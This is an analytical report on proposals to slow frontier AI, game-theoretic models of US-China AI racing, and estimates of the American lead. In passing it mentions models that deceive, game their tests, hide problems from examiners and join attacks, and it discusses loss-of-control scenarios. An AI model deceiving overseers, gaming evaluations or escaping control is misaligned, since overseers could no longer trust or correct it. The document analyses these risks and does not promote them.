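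In October 2025, a month before the draft treaty, the Future of Life Institute made the broadest demand, a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

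The proposal to prohibit superintelligence has the most absolute wording of the proposals, but its terms are among the vaguest. Read narrowly, it would permit any model short of superintelligence, including many that MIRI's treaty would forbid. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so governments enforcing the prohibition would need to set a limit some safe distance below it. MIRI's thresholds are one attempt to set that limit.

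| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | For how long | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for tools | Nobody | No term | Nobody yet | No condition |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Rate of unchecked progress | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then China if possible | As long as the American lead allows | Embedded evaluators | No condition |
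| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Use of new models in AI research; models whose capability outruns their safety | Frontier companies under US law | 60 to 90 days per major model, or until safety catches up | Agencies, licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Matching progress on safety |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chips, some research | Every country, led by the United States and China | Possibly decades | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Reliable alignment methods and controls on misuse |
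| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | No fixed term | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |

### What the time is for

Amodei wants the extra time mainly for alignment research. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong and how to build AI well. For example, researchers can read an agent's reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts when it decided to join the attack, and they can test whether a change in training prevents that decision. Anthropic is using its own six weeks partly to protect the new model's weights from theft.

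Others would use the time to build institutions. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) lists checks against secret development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared incident monitoring with plans for a crisis. Governments have to negotiate these measures, so the work is slower than laboratory research, but it would still be useful even if alignment turned out to be easy.

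Amodei claims that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Whether he is right depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Suppose that two years remain and that the necessary safety work will take between one and four years, with every length equally likely. The chance of finishing in time is then one in three, and a two-year delay would raise it to certainty. If the work could take anywhere from one to ten years, the same delay would still triple the chance of finishing in time, but only from one in nine to one in three. Scher and colleagues lean towards the longer range. They think even a five-year pause might not be enough, and they point out that developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or gaming their tests.

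Amodei's comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for his own argument. If researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may also learn little about more capable future models by studying today's. He could reply that models have changed in an important way since 2023, because they now plan, deceive and cooperate, and that later models will do the same things better. That seems plausible for many kinds of misbehaviour, but less so for problems that appear only when a model is clever enough to hide them from its examiners. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to be of this kind.

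The essay of 30 November puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, as Freedom Bunker reports. If that lead limits how long democracies can slow down, they could do so for at most a year, and only by using up the whole lead. A two-year slowdown would require China to slow down too, or tighter chip controls to lengthen the lead first. A six-week delay at one company is much shorter, and rivals were free to keep training. Even by Amodei's own reasoning, therefore, most of the benefit he describes depends on his third step.

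### Is pacing too weak?

Many people who share Amodei's fears think he asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, replied to the essay that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Mowshowitz supports audited risk reports but suspects that a reluctant company could game any rules written for them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and kept a separate one for its real decisions. He also asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want a pause if every relevant party, including China, joined it.

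Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: AI's benefits, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states will take the lead. Only the last would disappear if everyone took part. Anthropic had been more open to a pause in its June report. According to Fudan University, the report proposed a way for leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown or pause in frontier training under strict conditions.

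The best reply to the criticism that pacing is too weak is that it builds what a stricter agreement would need. A government that cannot tell whether a company has observed a 60-day wait will not be able to police a treaty, and MIRI's own gradual route also starts with transparency. But this reply holds only if the early steps lead to stricter ones, and a company could just as easily cite them as proof that nothing more is needed.

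### Who gains

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every item in his plan benefits Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. The law would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the September essay as a marketing ploy. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is attractive to a company near the front of the field.

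It is reasonable to suspect that the plan serves Anthropic's commercial interests, though the suspicion fits some parts much better than others. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would directly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But delaying a model while rivals continue is expensive, and giving regulators the power to block training would threaten Anthropic as much as any other developer. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance with the new rules as a defense against lawsuits, which is an odd position for someone seeking only commercial protection. Neither these points nor Anthropic's commercial interest settles whether the dangers are real. Supporters of a slowdown also include people with no product to sell, such as Hinton and Bengio.

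Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the rules would let incumbents shut out new competitors. He adds that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without saying how to control the officials who could switch it off. The thresholds help with the first problem, since a start-up would have no new duties until it had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or a very large research budget. The second objection is stronger because an agency that can block a training run for safety reasons could also block one to punish a company the government dislikes. Amodei's outline leaves the safeguards against that to lawmakers.

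### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a one-year delay would mean a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. MIRI's treaty would have far greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo useful capabilities, burden industry, give up the American lead and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse.

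A slowdown at the frontier would delay some of AI's benefits, but existing models would remain available, and much of their value in medicine and science is still unused. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on the size of the danger. About 60 million people die each year, which is less than one per cent of the world's population. Counting only lives, a one-year delay would therefore be justified if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every one of those deaths. Hinton puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, so for someone who accepts his estimate, removing a tenth of the risk would be enough to justify the delay. For someone who agrees with LeCun that the recent incidents were mostly bad engineering, the delay would give up a year of benefits to fix problems that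 better containment could fix sooner.

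## Why rivals race even when both would prefer to slow

Some heads of frontier companies say they would slow down if everyone else did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

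Two rivals that both prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race may still race, depending partly on what each expects to gain by racing while the other holds back.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two governments each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the government choosing, taking safety, money and power into account.

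| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability, in one government's opinion, that the other will slow down. Then:

- Slowing is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p.
- Racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p.

Racing is better by 2 − p, which is positive whatever p is. So both governments race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each they would get if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow don't help, because a government that fully believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

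Now change one number. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because a government that races is fairly likely to lose control of what it builds. Racing is then worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, and slowing is at least as good when

4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

Two governments that would both prefer to slow down are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Whether both are slowing down or both are racing, neither gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. Each government will slow down only if it is confident enough that the other will too. If that takes slightly more than 60 per cent confidence, two governments that are each 60 per cent confident will both race.

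At Davos, Hassabis indicated that he would pause if he knew others would, whereas a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even then. Amodei said only which outcome he preferred, which is compatible with either game.

### What a penalty can do

An agreement can turn the first game into the second. Suppose inspectors have a 2/3 chance of catching a government that races while its rival complies, and a government that is caught faces a penalty of 3. The expected penalty is 2/3 × 3 = 2, so the payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3. The other payoffs in the table stay the same.

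Even much less reliable inspectors could remove the gain from racing alone. If they catch cheating with probability d, racing alone is worth 5 − 3d, which is less than the 4 from slowing together as soon as d is above 1/3. But each government would still need to believe that the other will slow with a probability of at least 2/(1 + 3d). With d barely above 1/3, it would have to be almost certain. Even with perfect detection, it would need to be at least 50 per cent confident, because the penalty on the cheat does not compensate the government that slowed down alone.

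Reducing that loss also helps. In the second game, if slowing alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the required confidence would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient to AI-enabled attack, whatever course AI development takes. The strategy isn't intended to slow the race, but it might make a slowdown easier, because a country that could cope with being behind would risk less by slowing down.

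### Where the payoffs come from

The numbers so far are invented. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, derives the payoffs from four quantities. The first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from accidents, misuse and war. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

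When both are careful, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and an assurance game if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. A government that puts the cost at 1 is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 3 is in an assurance game.

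In both games, the best reply to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate too, because both games assume that one reckless project exposes everyone to all of c. A side that holds back alone therefore avoids none of the danger. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a second reckless project would surely add some risk, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those they would like to relax.

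In a repeated version of the game, the countries keep choosing until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, which can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish cheating. If the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, waiting until the danger is obvious could therefore make an agreement harder to keep.

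### Racing to the precipice

The model that most later work builds on is from 2013. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety a team would give up to finish first. Their model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
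- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to Δ/e to stay in front, and the risk of disaster is

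1 − Δ/e,

or zero if the lead is at least as large as e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70 per cent. Doubling the lead reduces it to 40 per cent, and so does halving the enmity. The first of these is more or less Amodei's plan of spending a lead on safety. The second would need no lead at all, but it asks rivals to mind less about losing to each other.

Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. The formulas in the paper produce these figures for a few cases:

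| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that cut corners. A US-Chinese agreement that left half a dozen companies racing inside each country would therefore remove only part of the pressure.

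Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that know they are nearly tied cut corners on safety, which they have less reason to do when they don't know where they stand. Risk is usually highest when every team knows every team's capability, though the last row of the table shows that it can be higher still when each team knows only its own.

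The model simplifies by assuming that every team has to race, that the race happens once, and that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add market structure and find that firms race above a critical market size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

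### Is it safer to know?

If knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous, the usual case for transparency looks doubtful, because embedded evaluators, incident reports and inspections all give rivals information about each other. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this problem, and add in a footnote that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement would need.

Part of the conflict comes from what the model allows. Its teams can't respond to one another over time, so information tells them how hard they must run and never that a rival has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the best model gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with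 its rival's. The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster, measured as a rate over time, compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety research cannot keep up a joint slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance game.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so firms will pace themselves at lower levels of risk. Funding safety research would therefore make a slowdown easier to sustain and the models safer.

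In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy encourages racing, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. If rivals see a new AI model only after a delay L, a firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead is worth three months of work at full speed, and the rival cannot win it back by racing later. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. They modeled firms that care only about profit, but they think the results may apply to the United States and China.

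Transparency can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh find that with quick detection, each side loses little by waiting until the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore prevent an outcome in which both stop early, and allow it again only once detection is very fast.

The most useful information for sustaining an agreement is whether a rival is keeping to the limit. Knowing the rival's exact lead or lag is more likely to tempt a government to race. Inspectors could in principle report compliance without revealing that gap, although the two are hard to separate when the agreement limits capability.

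### A race that defeats its own purpose

The argument for racing to superintelligence usually assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what is at stake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that anyone who holds them should not want a race.

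If an American AI project really would leave China defenceless, Beijing would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Washington might avoid an attack in three ways. China might not realise what was happening, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is hardly possible at the necessary scale. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be close and the US would have no margin for safety. Spying doesn't remove the problem either, because leaks would help China keep up, while a project that didn't leak would invite an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* likewise concludes that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

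The next risk is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if it escaped. It would also have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, and the faster it improved, the less time there would be to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, a race to protect democracy might end it, because the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own government.

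With dangers this large, Katzke and Futerman think the governments face an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. (The paper's table appears to have the payoffs for racing alone and restraint alone reversed.) Restraint is then worthwhile if the probability p that the other side also shows restraint is at least 1/9, so even poor inspections might be enough.

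In a less encouraging example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If Washington regards both outcomes as equally fatal, it will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the second figure to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. A government can therefore accept everything in their account of the dangers and still race until it sees such an agreement.

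The argument works well against people who hold both assumptions, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It does not apply to officials who want American AI to win markets or ordinary military advantages, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this was still the more common view in Washington in 2024.

### The case that it really is a prisoner's dilemma

Aschenbrenner objects to proposals for a treaty, arguing that "breakout" would be too easy. Either side could rush to build superintelligence and might win permanently before the other reacted. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that a country can hold nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked, whereas a country that keeps an AI agreement has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

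*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher from August 2026, quotes both men and works out the threshold. Let winning be worth W, let doom cost D, and let q be the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival pauses, building is a bad bet when qD > (1 − q)W, or

q > W/(W + D).

Ash's 50 per cent threshold is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will save them from old age may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

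Ash worries most about losing to a rival that cheats. The formula does not include the harm from such a loss, so that harm cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But the greater the harm, the more confident a government must be that its rival will slow down before slowing down itself. Aschenbrenner and Ash therefore make a stronger case that China cannot be trusted than that a stable agreement is impossible.

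*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, any safety measure that slows a country down makes it less secure, so every country does the minimum. A race is the only possible result because the formula leaves out disasters that would hit both countries. It may still accurately describe how governments think, since defeat by a rival seems a more immediate danger than losing control of AI.

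*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines both concerns in one model and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Consider the case where the two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to succeed. Under its formulas, racing is then the only outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the countries are in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if the other did. Above that, each would hold back even if the other raced. When one country has a clear lead, it is also possible that the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

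This range for cooperation is wide, but the model makes pausing rather attractive because it assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. The "moratorium" of Roussel and colleagues is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### Deterrence by sabotage

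Rivals might restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang expect a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state bids for AI dominance, others can sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Each state knows this and so has less reason to try. The three deny that they are advocating attacks. They compare their work to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, and also suggest ways to keep the stand-off stable.

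In the payoff table, sabotage works like the inspectors' penalty, except that it also lowers a government's payoff when both race. If it reduces the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 and of a joint race from 2 to 1, slowing is best when 4p ≥ 3p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/2. This threshold is lower than the one under the inspectors' penalty. Sabotage also requires no treaty and no inspectors on foreign soil.

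*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects first that this calculation leaves out the danger of war. It also argues that deterrence would probably slow AI for a while without stopping it permanently. And if companies protected their projects well against cyberattack, as everyone who fears the theft of model weights wants, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

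A government that threatens to attack a rival's AI project would also struggle to know when to act. AI projects become dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable, and a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving customers. The government could therefore attack a rival that has done nothing wrong, or wait until it is too late. The threat works best if both sides have agreed in advance what would justify an attack, but by then they are close to negotiating a limit.

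Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful that countries would threaten sabotage without carrying it out. In his basic game between the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both do it. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a first strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument depends on governments fearing sabotage enough to hold back, but the governments in Root's game tolerate it.

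### Which game the governments think they are in

The American government talks as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which implies that A − B in the RAND model is enormous. Kratsios has referred to "so-called existential risk," which implies that c is close to zero. Anyone who believes both claims should race regardless of what China does.

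China's beliefs are harder to determine. Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but the philosophy teacher who points this out is unsure what to make of it. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the best model. If that is right, Beijing gains less from racing alone than Washington thinks, and may not see itself as racing for AGI.

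One government's belief that it is in a prisoner's dilemma can lead both to race. If Washington believes this, it will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing may be in an assurance game, in which it would prefer to slow down if Washington did, but its best response to a rival that is certain to race is to race too. American officials would then see the behavior they expected, even though China would have slowed down if the United States had.

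Talk of a race can start this process. Suppose that both governments are in the assurance game and each is 70 per cent confident in the other, so both slow down. A speech about winning no matter what reduces one government's confidence to 60 per cent, below the two-thirds it needs, and it speeds up. The other notices and does the same, though neither government's interests have changed. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models trust as the belief that a rival isn't a "crazy type" who never stops, and when trust is low enough, every outcome is a race that ends in disaster. A government that boasts that it will never stop gives its rival reason to think it is that type. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh uses the phrase "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a chapter on the rhetoric of the AI race.

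Such talk can also change how people judge the payoffs. Bauschard notes that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the state will keep control of the same systems. Someone who reasons this way forgets the risk of disaster when thinking about the rival, which makes an assurance game look like a prisoner's dilemma.

Promises of restraint would not be enough to reverse this. In both versions of the table, a government that intends to race still does better if its rival slows down, so it has good reason to promise restraint anyway, and its rival has good reason to doubt the promise. Actions that a government planning to race would want to avoid, such as admitting inspectors or delaying a valuable project, would be more convincing.

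## How large the American lead is, and what chip controls do

How long the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead depends on how large that lead is. Estimates from 2026 range from about three months to a year and a half, largely because they measure different things.

### Measuring the gap

The lowest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning author Raschka (2026). It takes the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day and shrinks abruptly when a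 better open-weight model is released, so a single reading is weak evidence of a trend.

Averages are steadier: *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Epoch AI equates the later gap with the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

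Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection depends almost entirely on the closed-model figure, though. In its June report, Anthropic put the doubling time for frontier task lengths at roughly four months, and at that rate the gap would hardly close.

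Cybersecurity tests show a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

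An average lead measured in months can hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of Moonshot's previous model. The testers gave each AI model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and recorded how far it got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 32.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten tries.

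Developers can also tune a model to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. This difference may explain part of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same.

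Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, on a ranking based on people's votes between anonymous answers. A lead of that size means that voters prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. The ranking is a fair measure of what ordinary users notice, but most users never ask for anything that would reveal a difference between two very capable models.

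In September 2026, President Trump gave the highest estimate. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," he told reporters, adding that some people say two years (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This is the weakest of the estimates because he did not say how he measured the lead and was explaining why he would not slow down.

| Source | What it compares | Chinese or open-weight lag |
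|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best public models on a general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average on a general index since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, maths and reasoning | 8 months |
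| Trump, September 2026 | Nothing specified | 12 to 18 months |

Chinese commentators who want China to win accept estimates in the middle of this range. In *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, FuneralAI, a satirical Chinese blog on the industry, tells its readers not to deceive themselves. It describes the summer's best Chinese models as a generation behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and leaves open whether the gap is six months or four.

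### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these tests cover released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose that the leading American laboratory has a model for m months before releasing it, and the leading Chinese laboratory for n months. Then

true gap = public gap + m − n.

If the public gap is three months, m is 4 and n is 1, then the true gap is six months. Unreleased models matter particularly for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access to it.

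Most of the measurements also err in the other direction, overstating the American lead, because they count only open-weight models and some Chinese developers keep their best work closed. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed a model that it described as second only to Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. On balance, the true gap seems most likely to be four to nine months, wider in hacking and narrower in everyday work.

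The American lead determines who gets an ability first, but a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on versions that users had not yet updated, for about $1,000 per attack.

### Chips, factories and power stations

The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's compute, so even if every other chip were in China, it would have nearly three times as much as China. It seems odd that so large an advantage produces a lead of only a few months.

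A rough calculation explains why. The stock of compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow about threefold a year, so the leader's effective compute grows about ninefold. If a country has a third of the leader's compute and knows the same algorithms, its lag in years is

log 3 / log 9 = 1/2,

or six months. With a ninth of the compute it would lag by a year, and it would need to have as little as one part in 81 to lag by two years. National totals are a crude guide to what one laboratory can spend on one model, but the pattern probably holds. A large difference in hardware buys a modest lead, and the lead stays the same size as long as the ratio does.

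Chinese factories supply only some of the AI chips that the country's developers want. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an Nvidia H100, they would have added little more than one per cent to a world stock equivalent to 17.1 million H100s. Chinese output has grown since, and Kessler had a reason to present his controls as a success, but the shortage is real. PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026) quotes Bank of America analysts who still referred to "persistent hardware/compute capacity constraints in China" when Kimi K3 came out.

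China is much better placed than the United States on electricity. It generates more than twice as much, while American data centres often wait years for a grid connection. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, argued that subsidised power lets Chinese companies make do with less efficient chips, according to the Russian site Ferra.ru's *Глава Nvidia предсказал победу Китая над США в гонке ИИ-технологий*. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but the arithmetic supports his argument. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or about 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $500 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. A Chinese chip that used twice the power for the same work would add only another $500 a year, while the American chip costs about $30,000. Cheap power therefore easily makes up for inefficient chips, but it doesn't help a company that cannot get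 enough chips of any kind.

### What a one-sided slowdown buys

Suppose that the follower advances by one month's worth of progress each month, and the leader, who is L months ahead, slows to a fraction f of that speed. The gap closes by 1 − f each month, so the lead lasts

T = L / (1 − f) months.

In that time the leader makes fT months of progress where it would otherwise have made T. The delay it has gained is

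T − fT = (1 − f) × L / (1 − f) = L.

A leader that uses up its lead by slowing down gains a delay equal to that lead, whatever speed it chooses. With a six-month lead, it gains six months whether it pauses completely for six months or runs at half speed for a year. At 80 per cent of full speed, the lead lasts two and a half years, but the delay is still six months. Going slower only brings forward the date when the leader must speed up again or fall behind. If it wants to keep three months of its lead, it can gain only three months of delay.

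Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. A slowdown by American companies alone would gain three months by Raschka's figure for the American lead, eight by CAISI's, and twelve to eighteen by Trump's. If Trump is right, the United States has more room to slow down alone than almost anyone else thinks, although he drew the opposite conclusion.

But followers learn from leaders, so the follower would probably slow down too. Let k be the share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader's progress. When the leader drops to speed f, the follower drops to 1 − k(1 − f), and the gap closes by only (1 − k)(1 − f) each month. The delay gained becomes

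L / (1 − k).

In the earlier example, the leader is six months ahead and slows to half speed. If k = ½, the follower slows to three-quarters of its old speed. It now needs 24 months to catch up, and the leader gains 12 months.

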